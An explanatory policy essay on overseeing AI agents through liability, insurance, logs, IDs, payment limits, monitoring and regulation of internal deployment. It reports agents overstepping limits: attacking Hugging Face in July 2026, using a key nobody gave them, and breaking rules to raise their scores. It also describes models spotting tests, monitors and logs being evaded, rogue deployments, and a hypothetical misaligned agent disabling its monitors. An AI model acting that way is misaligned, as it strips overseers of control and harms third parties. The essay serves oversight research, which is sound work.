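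Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that agents create significant and unpredictable legal risks. Unpredictable liability can make a company more cautious overall, but it does little to help the company choose safeguards. Under the deterrence model, a company needs some idea of how much each safeguard would reduce its liability.

### Charging for near misses

Because there is a limit to what a company can pay after a catastrophe, one option is to charge it earlier, for smaller accidents. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system does limited harm that could plausibly have been catastrophic.

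The $10 billion developer shows how this might work. Its disaster would leave $90 billion unpaid. Suppose its agents also have a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a near miss, so that there are 100 near misses for every disaster. For each one, a court could charge

$90 billion / 100 = $900 million.

The developer would then expect to pay $9 million a year for near misses and $1 million a year for disasters. The total of $10 million equals the full expected harm from a disaster. A measure that halved both risks would save the developer $5 million a year, so paying $2 million for it would be worthwhile.

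American courts would probably not make such an award today. If the near miss did $5 million of damage, the punitive damages would be 180 times the loss, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. Courts also usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, a requirement Weil would drop. And a jury would have to estimate how often near misses turn into disasters, so an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high.

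Liability could also lead a developer to prevent the kinds of accident that courts punish without making a disaster less likely, for example by training agents to behave well in situations that resemble past incidents.

### Insurance

Insurers could make deterrence more reliable, because they would have to pay for accidents that a small company could not afford. If an insurer charges less for agents with spending limits, logs and human approval, deployers have an immediate reason to add these safeguards. Weil would require AI developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase.

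An insurance premium gives a company a reason to make its agents safer only if the premium depends on the risk. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found evidence of this effect in a study of leaking underground fuel tanks. Michigan had paid for cleanups from a public fund that charged owners the same fee however good their tanks were. After the state ended the fund and owners had to buy private insurance, which was more expensive for riskier tanks, costly leaks fell by more than 20%.

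Insurers knew a lot about fuel tanks, including how leaks varied with age and construction. They have much less experience with agents, and one model may fail for thousands of customers on the same day. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single error that caused thousands of losses at once. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded to insure agents, combines its policies with a safety standard and audits, which could help supply the data insurers lack.

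The liability rules for American nuclear plants offer a partial model for the largest accidents involving AI agents. Reactor operators buy private insurance and must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. But the law limits their total payments, so the incentive doesn't reflect the full damage of the worst accidents.

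### Records that could be used in court

A log can show that a deployer took care, or that it ignored a warning. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies to keep detailed logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. But a company may prefer not to keep a log that it expects to hurt it. Several American judges have criticised Google for letting employees' chats disappear during lawsuits, and one told jurors they could assume that the missing messages would have hurt the company. That kind of penalty normally applies only to records lost after a company should have expected a lawsuit, so a deployer that never recorded its agent's reasoning may have broken no rule.

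OpenAI's experience after July could discourage companies from being open. OpenAI let in outside investigators, and coverage of California's case has since cited their estimate of how many agents joined the attack. The state still accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI describes its effort as extensive and transparent. Fifteen states have also demanded more information from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. Punitive damages for near misses would make this problem worse, because many of them happen inside a company, where no outsider would notice.

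In the United States, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a safety rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI agents could spare a developer a penalty if it promptly reported an agent's escape that had been contained, while leaving the developer liable to anyone it had harmed.

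Governments could also reduce liability for companies that adopt visibility measures, an arrangement known as a safe harbour. Some US states already have safe harbours for data security. Ohio gives companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against certain claims after a data breach, while Connecticut shields them only from punitive damages.

For agents, Connecticut's approach looks safer, because protecting companies only from punitive damages would leave the incentive from ordinary damages in place. If the deployer in the shopping example bears 80% of its customers' losses, the five-cent check saves it 7.2 cents. If a safe harbour halved its liability in return for keeping logs, the check would save it only 3.6 cents. The deployer would then keep the logs but drop the check, and its agent would make more mistakes.

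Small deployers need different treatment because much of the cost of testing and logging is fixed. A system that costs $50,000 a year works out at half a cent per purchase for a deployer that handles 10 million purchases, but 50 cents for one that handles 100,000, far more than the nine cents of harm that the check in the example prevents. Texas adjusts its safe harbour for data breaches to the size of the business. Companies with fewer than 20 employees need only basic steps such as password rules and staff training, while those with 100 to 249 must follow a full security standard. Small deployers could also buy monitoring from the company that supplies their model.

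Exempting small firms altogether would be risky, because they are the least able to pay damages after an accident. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for long-term harm increased, apparently because large companies were leaving dangerous work to firms with few assets to lose. An AI company could similarly move its riskiest agents to a subsidiary with few assets. Rules based on what an agent can do, as well as on the size of the firm that runs it, would make this harder.

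## What do identification and logging cost in privacy and market power?

Logs that help a court decide who should pay for an agent's mistake also describe its user's life. In a year, an agent might book its user's flights, move a medical appointment, send out job applications and transfer money to a relative. Without the agent, this information would be split among the airline, the clinic, the employers and the bank. The deployer's log combines it, often with the user's reasons.

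In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues warn that if agents replace people in enough activities, information about agents may be as revealing as information about their users. Agents may even be easier to watch than people because so much of what they do passes through a few deployers, so a government that wanted to follow someone could go to one company instead of dozens. People who run their own agents on rented computers still face this problem, since a few compute providers dominate that market and could infer sensitive information about them.

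Users also have to trust privacy settings that they cannot check. Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in agent and a setting that controls access to the user's browsing history. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports on a suit over whether that setting works.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest way to reduce the privacy risk of logging is to delete records early. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024, Google's "no-logging" option for business customers still kept logs for 72 hours, for practical reasons. Deleting records after three days protects a traveller from a data breach a year later, but it destroys the evidence of an overcharge before the card statement arrives.

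Another option is to release only statistics. Differential privacy, a method that Chan and colleagues suggest, adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's record was included:

published count = true count + noise

If each person can change the count by at most one, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by about 10 on average. Suppose a hiring agent advances 1,050 of 3,500 applicants from one group and 945 of 3,500 from another. The gap of 105 would still be visible, but at a company with eight applicants, the noise would hide any such gap. A rejected applicant also could not use the statistics to learn about their own case, and somebody would still have to hold the original records.

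Investigators who need individual cases could get records without names, but those records can still identify users. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Chinese identity system, points out that when an agent books appointments for one household, its actions reveal which household it serves.

Selective disclosure gives each party only the facts it needs. In their ID paper, Chan and colleagues discuss an agent's standing instructions, which may contain private information and may also contain a jailbreak (text designed to defeat the model's safeguards). Software could check the instructions and show a shop only whether they contain a jailbreak, but the shop would then depend on whoever ran the check.

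Limits on access work in a similar way. An investigator might have to name the records they want and convince an independent adjudicator that they need them. This suits a reported scam, where the investigator knows which agent to ask about, but not a search for patterns that nobody has noticed. To help it find such patterns, the American futures regulator, the CFTC, collects the identities of traders above a certain size so that it can add up one trader's accounts at several brokers.

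Finally, an independent body such as a data trust could act on behalf of the people the records describe and decide who may use them. A deployer could no longer sell the records or hand them over without its approval. But the deployer would still see the data while running the agent, and if the trust stored copies, thieves would have another target.

### China's split between names and agents

He and colleagues describe a national system that goes further than selective disclosure. No shop, app or other company learns who is behind an agent, but a legal authority can find out. The paper was written before the system's planned public launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no data from its use.

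A person first verifies their identity, including with a face scan, through a service run by China's Ministry of Public Security. The ministry sends a reference number and confirmation that the person is real, but not their name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency. The person then installs connector software and registers each agent's public key with the Center, which issues a credential showing that the agent is linked to a verified person.

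When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, the connector uses the credential to produce a fresh proof for that request. The service checks the proof and keeps it. The resulting knowledge is divided as follows:

| Organisation | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Reference number and name | Any record of the person's agents |
| State Information Center | Reference number and agents | The name |
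| China Internet Network Information Center | Agents' public addresses and keys | Any link to a person |
| Shops and other services | Proofs from agents that contacted them | The name and the reference number |

If an agent defrauds someone, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to disclose the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to match that number to a name. Only the authority ever holds both records, so a thief who broke into either database would not learn who owned which agent.

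The protection depends on the authority following the law. The software has no mechanism to block an improper order, and a state that can compel both organisations can identify anyone it likes, including many people at once. Each organisation may log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace. The system does not notify the people it helps to identify.

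He and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They would accept such a system only where companies threaten people's privacy more than the state does, and where courts credibly constrain the authority. They decline to judge whether China meets these conditions. They are also poorly placed to judge, since they include the system's architect and staff of the institutions that operate it, and the first author's company owns part of the operating venture. There is good reason to doubt that China meets the conditions. The Ministry of Public Security runs China's police, so the body that holds the names may also be the one investigating, and Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party.

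A stronger design would use cryptography to divide the power to reveal a name among, say, five bodies, so that at least three would have to agree. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better. But it would be harder to run nationally, and a state that appointed all five bodies might still control them.

The Chinese design also makes some everyday problems harder to solve. A cheated customer cannot find the agent's owner without starting a legal process, which is hardly worthwhile for a small loss. A shop can block an agent but not its owner, who can register another. Criminals can pay someone to pass the identity check once, then register any number of agents in that person's name. Registration is voluntary under current law, but it would become hard to avoid if most services demanded it.

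### Amazon, Perplexity and the power to refuse

An online shop that can recognise agents can also block them. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud because the agent in its Comet browser did not disclose when it was shopping for a customer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon argued in a statement that such agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate".

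An identifier would satisfy Amazon's demand for openness. In the rest of its statement, Amazon claims the right to refuse agents, which identifiers would make easier to enforce. Amazon has a commercial interest in which agents it refuses, because it has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys products from other companies' websites (PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*). Perplexity told the appeals court that the ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

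The March 2026 injunction against Perplexity's agent never took effect, because the courts put it on hold during the appeal (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw it out. Rijo (2026) explains the reasoning in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the customer's machine. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

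The court also said an injunction would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision and wrote that large companies too often use the hacking law to bully small ones. In September the court left its ruling in place.

The ruling may not protect every agent. OpenAI's dots, for example, browse from computers in the cloud, so a court could find that OpenAI itself was accessing the shop. Amazon can also invoke its terms of service. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court about its servers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The dispute is now back in the lower court, which has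 yet to settle the question of Amazon's contractual rights.

Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Some of Amazon's concerns are reasonable, since a shop has to protect its customers' accounts. But agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block. If agents are regularly blocked for identifying themselves, developers will have a strong reason to disguise them, and investigators will lose the information identifiers were meant to provide.

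Visa and Mastercard could become gatekeepers for many shops at once, because they decide which agents to register. They have less reason than Amazon to exclude a rival shopping agent, since they earn fees whichever agent makes the purchase. But they might be less willing to register an agent that steers customers towards bank transfers, which avoid card fees.

Chan and colleagues warn that if useful services admit only agents from certified deployers, people will have to use those deployers, even ones that log too much. A certified agent might also work badly in the user's language. And government pressure or industry lobbying could influence which deployers get certified.

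### Certificates for everyone, or only for risky actions?

Chan and colleagues suggest open certification as an alternative, modelled on the non-profit Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections, free and automatically. The website's software proves that it controls the site's address, for example by publishing a code that Let's Encrypt has chosen, and nobody has to approve the business behind the site.

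A similar service could give an ID to any agent whose software proves that it holds a particular key. Open-source tools would let people who run their own agents use the service without going through a large deployer. A shop could recognise a returning agent and block it if it had caused trouble before.

If IDs are free, a blocked agent can return with a new one. A shop could demand a deposit or proof that a real person is behind the ID, but this would bring back some of the barriers and privacy problems that open certification was meant to avoid. A certificate also wouldn't show that an agent is honest, since fraudulent agents could get one, just as fraudulent websites can get one from Let's Encrypt. Open certification would weaken gatekeepers only if shops and card networks accepted the certificates, as web browsers accept those from Let's Encrypt.

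Requiring IDs only for high-stakes actions would reduce the harm to both privacy and competition. Chan and colleagues give priority to services such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and to business uses over personal ones. An agent could then compare fares anonymously but would need an ID to order a dangerous chemical. However, it is hard to decide in advance which services are high-stakes. A list written before July 2026 might well have left out Hugging Face, and an agent can do serious damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

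### When control over agents is itself dangerous

Some of these problems matter mainly as present harms. Leaking people's medical appointments or keeping a rival's shopping agent off the market can hurt many people without making a catastrophe more likely. Central control over approval could raise catastrophic risk, because whoever can approve or disable most agents could gain great power over a society that depends on them.

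In China's system, authorised government agencies can ask the State Information Center to cut off a person's agents without learning the person's name. He and colleagues call this a pseudonymous "kill switch" and write that it is unsettled which agencies may use it and how a person could appeal. The switch could stop a dangerous group of agents or disable a political opposition's agents. A misaligned agent that gained access to such a system could also approve copies of itself or shut down agents monitoring it.

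Concentration can also make accidents worse. If approval rules leave only a few deployers in business, more agents will share the same models and weaknesses. One successful attack could then affect banks, shops and public services at the same time.

Safety researchers therefore have their own reasons to worry, as FATE researchers do, about who controls these measures. One body could hold the power to identify an agent's owner and another the power to disable the agent. An emergency shutdown could expire unless a court renewed it. These limits would slow some legitimate interventions, so the initial emergency shutdown would have to be quick.

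Privacy and safety also conflict less for some of the most dangerous agents than for ordinary ones. An AI company's internal research agents mostly handle code and experiments, so detailed logs would reveal trade secrets but relatively little about anyone's private life. Regulators could require much fuller records from these agents than from one that manages a family's email.

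## Would today's oversight measures work on more capable agents?

Measures that act from outside the agent should hold up better as agents improve than those that rely on its obedience. A $400 spending limit enforced by a bank holds whatever the agent intends, but an instruction not to spend more than $400 works only if the agent follows it. The joint agenda's fifth premise, that what firms build now will still work on more capable agents, may therefore be true of only some measures.

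Greater capability also helps oversight in some ways. An agent that makes fewer mistakes overspends less often and follows a shop's rules more reliably. But if the agent or the person using it has a reason to get around a measure, a more capable agent can find more ways to do it. The incidents of July 2026 suggest that an agent can have such a reason simply because a rule keeps it from getting a good score.

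### What each measure takes for granted

Identifiers are reliable only if the operator is honest and nobody else can use the agent's private key. Digital signatures should remain hard to forge if companies keep their methods current, but getting hold of a key is easier than forging a signature. At PocketOS, an agent running an early 2026 model found and used a key that nobody had given it for the task. Deployers can reduce this risk by keeping the key in separate software that signs the agent's requests without letting the agent read the key.

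The certificates attached to an ID will probably become outdated sooner than the ID. A certificate based on safety tests is reliable only if the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities.

Payment checks limit losses only if the agent has no other way to pay and the limit stays low. The second condition may be less likely to hold. After a year without trouble at a $400 limit, a company may raise it to $40,000 because a more capable agent can do more with a bigger budget. The check would still work, but it would protect much less. The combined limit across agents also has to be tolerable, since 50 agents with $400 limits can together spend $20,000.

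Real-time monitoring assumes that the monitor can recognise harm and that reviewers can keep up. Suppose a deployer's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flag, the false alarms alone take

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 10 minutes ≈ 167 hours a day,

which is full-time work for about 21 people. With ten times as many actions, the deployer would need about 210. Reid and colleagues include this kind of saturation among the dangers of large groups of agents, along with messages between agents that people can no longer follow.

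Deployers can give most of the reviewing to AI. In their infrastructure paper, Chan and colleagues think AI systems could eventually spot problems better than people do, but they note that better monitors cost more to run and that a deployer could save money by using a weak one. The effectiveness of monitoring would then depend on whether monitors improve as fast as the agents they watch. Monitors have some advantages, since the deployer chooses what they can see and can run several on the same action. These advantages shrink if the monitor and the agent use the same model and therefore miss the same problems.

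OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer can be far more effective than monitoring only their actions and answers. But Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warn that different training methods, different data or larger models could make the written reasoning less informative. They propose tests to track whether this is happening, which would give developers some warning. Reid and colleagues make the wider point that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last.

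Activity logs share this weakness when they record reasoning, but much less when they record actions. A $430 payment will be just as easy to read in a more capable agent's log. Logs are also reliable only if nobody has changed or suppressed the records, so it is safer for outsiders to keep them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes logs and monitoring dashboards as valuable targets because an attacker who controls them can make a compromised agent look harmless.

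Rollbacks work only if someone notices the damage in time and the damage is reversible. Both conditions are harder to meet with more capable agents, because they can do more before anyone looks and people will trust them with more serious work. If an agent published a dangerous biological design, for example, the company using it could not recall the design the way it could restore a deleted database.

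Liability influences the people who build and run agents, so it doesn't matter whether the agent cares about being sued. But liability needs a traceable defendant who can afford to pay, and a more capable agent can cause losses that exceed even a large firm's assets.

### Agents that work inside AI companies

The most capable agents often work inside the companies that develop them, where shops and banks never deal with them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why outsiders find this work hard to oversee. Outsiders can learn about a public product from complaints, news stories and independent research even if its developer discloses nothing, but they have none of these sources for an internal system. An internal system may also run with fewer safeguards, since companies use "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request, for some of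 their research. It may also be able to change the company's code or start training new models, which no outside customer's chatbot can do.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR considered whether the agents had the ability to start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether existing safeguards would stop them.

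METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months as capabilities improved. METR made this assessment before the July attack on Hugging Face, and the models have improved a good deal since.

The exercise was valuable but depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove their own private information from the report. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. An auditor with legal powers would have less reason to leave out such claims.

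Internal agents are easier to oversee in one respect, because a single company controls everything around them. It can give each agent an ID, log all its work and stop it without anyone else's permission. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents normally has access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that people see only the cases it flags. Less than 0.1% of the traffic escapes monitoring, mostly in unusual or local setups. That is good coverage, but if the agents had ten million conversations a year, up to 10,000 would still go unmonitored, and the unusual setups may be riskier than the rest.

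Regulation has started to catch up. In April 2025 *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that no governance of internal deployment existed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed later that year, explicitly address internal use. Kwon and Casper describe what they and two other sets of rules provide:

| Rules | Treatment of internal agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independent checks the summaries |
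| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration of developers | Registration identifies developers but not their internal systems |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Appear to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use | Companies decide which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |
| Proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Regulators could request code and data | Enforcement begins only when a company releases a system |

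A quarterly summary is a slow way to learn about agents that can break into another company within days. Kwon and Casper contrast these rules with those for American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Similar on-site inspection and live monitoring at the largest AI companies would improve oversight of internal agents more than any extension of the payment schemes.

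Ordinary companies have a smaller version of the same problem. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines whether public information could reveal a loss of control. It finds that a company's cloud-based agents leave few traces that outsiders can follow unless something leaks. Staff may also use AI tools without their employer's approval, so even the employer may not know which agents to monitor.

### Agents without a deployer, and agents that pass for people

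An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone can download it and build an agent around it. Such an agent has a user but no separate deployer to attach an ID, monitor it or keep its logs. In 2024, Chan and colleagues thought deployers still probably accounted for a substantial share of agents' activity, because the most capable models were available only through them.

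That protection has weakened. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that a weaker model can close some of the gap with a stronger one by doing more computation on each task. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A user with a downloaded model and enough computing power may therefore get closer to the performance of the best commercial agents than the model's ranking suggests.

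Other agents avoid special treatment because they use websites through an ordinary browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) examines whether a website can recognise them. The researchers built a test site with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same tasks. The agents' browsers often looked alike, but the agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students and from each other. A classifier trained on these differences detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

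Part of the problem is that older systems sort all visitors into humans and bots. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that two such detectors mistook 34.5% and 39.1% of AI agents for humans. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the mistakes disappeared on their test data. But the detectors recognised the software that controlled the browser, not how the agent reasoned, so an update to that software could make agents harder to recognise even if the model stayed the same. Wang and colleagues similarly expect that future agents may behave more like people.

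Websites could instead attract agents to a separate interface by making it faster and simpler than the pages for people. Chan and colleagues proposed this in their infrastructure paper when agents still struggled with ordinary websites, and warned that the opportunity might not last. Personal agents can now use an ordinary browser well enough to arrange travel, so a site has to offer them something else, such as higher request limits.

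### Oversight by compute providers and websites

Agents without a deployer still need hardware, and many users rent it. Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could look for customers running agents on a large scale and ask them to prove that they have IDs, monitoring or logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that providers already record what hardware a customer uses, for how long and with how much power. It also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that providers count a customer's hours of chip use and send warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

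Companies that host models can see more. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the four vendors it examined already record how much text goes in and out of the model with each request, because they bill for it. These records could reveal a sudden increase in one customer's activity, but they wouldn't show whether the customer was running a call centre or committing fraud.

Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of cloud oversight and find problems with each. Checks on customers' identities may conflict with privacy rules. Software could scan customers' activity for dangerous content, but this is much harder when a customer rents bare hardware and runs its own model. Unusual patterns of computation are useful evidence only if misuse needs far more computing power than legitimate work does. Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. For example, if a content filter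 raised an alarm during a spike in use, a provider might inspect a few records, unless the customer was a verified business whose work explained both the alarm and the spike.

Even then, a customer could divide its work among several providers or countries. Compute checks also work poorly against a single agent, which may need little hardware to do serious damage. They would have added little in July, because a provider checking which customer was behind the attack on Hugging Face would have found OpenAI, a company it had good reason to trust.

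The other extension relies on websites, banks and other services. A bank could refuse agents that lack an ID from a trusted deployer, which would give people who run their own agents a reason to get one. Chan and colleagues expect many to comply for convenience, because agents usually work better through an interface designed for software. A determined user could still have the agent pose as a person. For risky actions, a service could demand proof that a human is involved. It would then need a method that capable agents cannot fool with forged or stolen documents and that doesn't force everyone else to reveal who they are.

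### Should anyone expect present measures to last?

People who expect the measures to work on more capable agents have three main arguments. First, common standards are hard to add once millions of systems work without them. Second, institutions learn how to investigate, insure and regulate agents by dealing with small incidents, and they cannot gain that experience in the middle of a disaster. Third, as Chan and colleagues argue, restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do.

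The argument about access is the most convincing because it doesn't require anyone to know an agent's goals. Its practical weakness is that people deploy capable agents to do difficult work, which usually needs wider access. Access restrictions may therefore disappear because customers find them annoying, even if no agent defeats them.

Critics worry that a regulator who sees IDs, logs and signed payments in wide use may wrongly conclude that agents are under control, when these tools have only been used against ordinary mistakes and ordinary criminals. Tuning the tools to fraud would make this worse. Suppose a company tests its monitor on 10,000 bad actions, of which 9,990 are frauds and ten are attempts to disable oversight. A monitor that catches every fraud but none of the attempts to disable oversight scores 99.9%. The company would find the problem only if it reported the two scores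 separately, which takes almost no extra work and should be standard practice.

The measures could also draw effort away from alignment research. This matters little when a card network funds them, because it would never have spent that money on alignment research. It matters more inside AI companies, where the same few specialists might either improve a payment filter or find out why training produced agents that attack strangers' computers. External controls give researchers more time to do that work but cannot replace it, because any agent that can do its job has some freedom it could misuse.

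### Four older systems of oversight

The history of website certificates supports both sides. Netscape introduced encrypted web connections in the mid-1990s, but Firefox users did not load half of their pages over them until early 2017. Adding security to a system that already worked without it took more than 20 years and required free certificates from Let's Encrypt and warnings from browser makers.

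A serious failure also led to improvements in the system. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt. Google then developed public logs that anyone can check for false certificates, and since 2018 its Chrome browser has required authorities to record new certificates in them. But fraudulent sites adopted certificates too, and by late 2020, 84% of phishing sites used encrypted connections, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group.

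**Customer checks against money laundering** are the least encouraging precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar checks for cloud customers as a natural extension of their success in finance, but the evidence for that success is thin. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. The checks may also deter some crimes, which cannot be measured this way, and banks' records help the police after an arrest. Still, a measure that intercepts so little would be a poor defence against a harm that must not happen even once.

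Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients check who those clients are, as international rules call for. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. A know-your-agent scheme could fail in the same way if the companies that register agents earn money from each registration and rarely face an inspection.

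Flight recorders are much less useful if they don't record the right data. Boeing 737s crashed in Colorado in 1991 and near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing everyone on board. Neither plane's recorder had captured the position of the rudder, and it took investigators until 1999 to conclude that a rudder fault had caused the second crash. By then the American aviation regulator had ordered airlines to record much more. This is good evidence that institutions learn from accidents, and a reason to log more about agents than the last investigation needed.

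An agent's log needs protection from the agent, because recorders work less well against someone who doesn't want a record. In 1997, both flight recorders on SilkAir Flight 185 stopped shortly before the plane dived into a river in Indonesia. American investigators concluded that a pilot had probably crashed it deliberately, but Indonesian investigators could not determine the cause.

**Reports by large traders** failed because not every exchange had to send them to regulators. In August 2006 the New York Mercantile Exchange told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its bets on natural gas. Amaranth did so, but increased its bets on another exchange that did not have to send the same reports. The fund lost about $6 billion the following month. Congress closed much of the gap in 2008. A rule for agents that covered commercial products but not internal ones, or card payments but not bank transfers,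 would encourage a similar shift to whatever it left out.

Building a more complete record after a crisis is slow. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, American regulators took nearly five months to reconstruct and explain a few minutes of trading. In 2012 they required a single record of all stock and options orders, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020.

All four systems therefore support building standards early without expecting the first version to be good enough. They improved because the failures were survivable and left people able to change the rules. Learning from small incidents is a sound strategy for scams and for losses of oversight as limited as those of July. It gives much less protection if nobody can undo the first serious failure of a very capable agent.

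### Which measures are most likely to last?

This ranking is a judgement about durability, from most to least likely to carry over. It is not a ranking of importance.

1. **Payment checks and other limits on access.** They work whatever the agent wants, provided that a bank or other outside system enforces them. Payment checks themselves won't reach agents inside AI companies, but the same method can restrict which computers and keys those agents can use. The main danger is that people will loosen the limits.
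2. **Activity logs.** Records of actions should remain readable, especially if outsiders hold copies. Records of reasoning may become less informative.
3. **Identifiers.** They should keep working for companies that want to be found, however capable their agents become. They do little about operators who avoid them or agents that use someone else's key.
4. **Real-time monitoring.** Its value depends on whether monitors keep pace with agents, which nobody can promise. It is also the only measure here that can catch a harmful action that no rule has anticipated, so it probably deserves more research than the three above it.
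5. **Liability.** It will go on influencing solvent companies whose agents do traceable harm. It weakens as the possible losses grow, and it has little hold on people who run agents anonymously.
6. **Rollbacks.** They will remain useful for wrong tickets and deleted files, but the harms that make more capable agents frightening are mostly ones that nobody can reverse.
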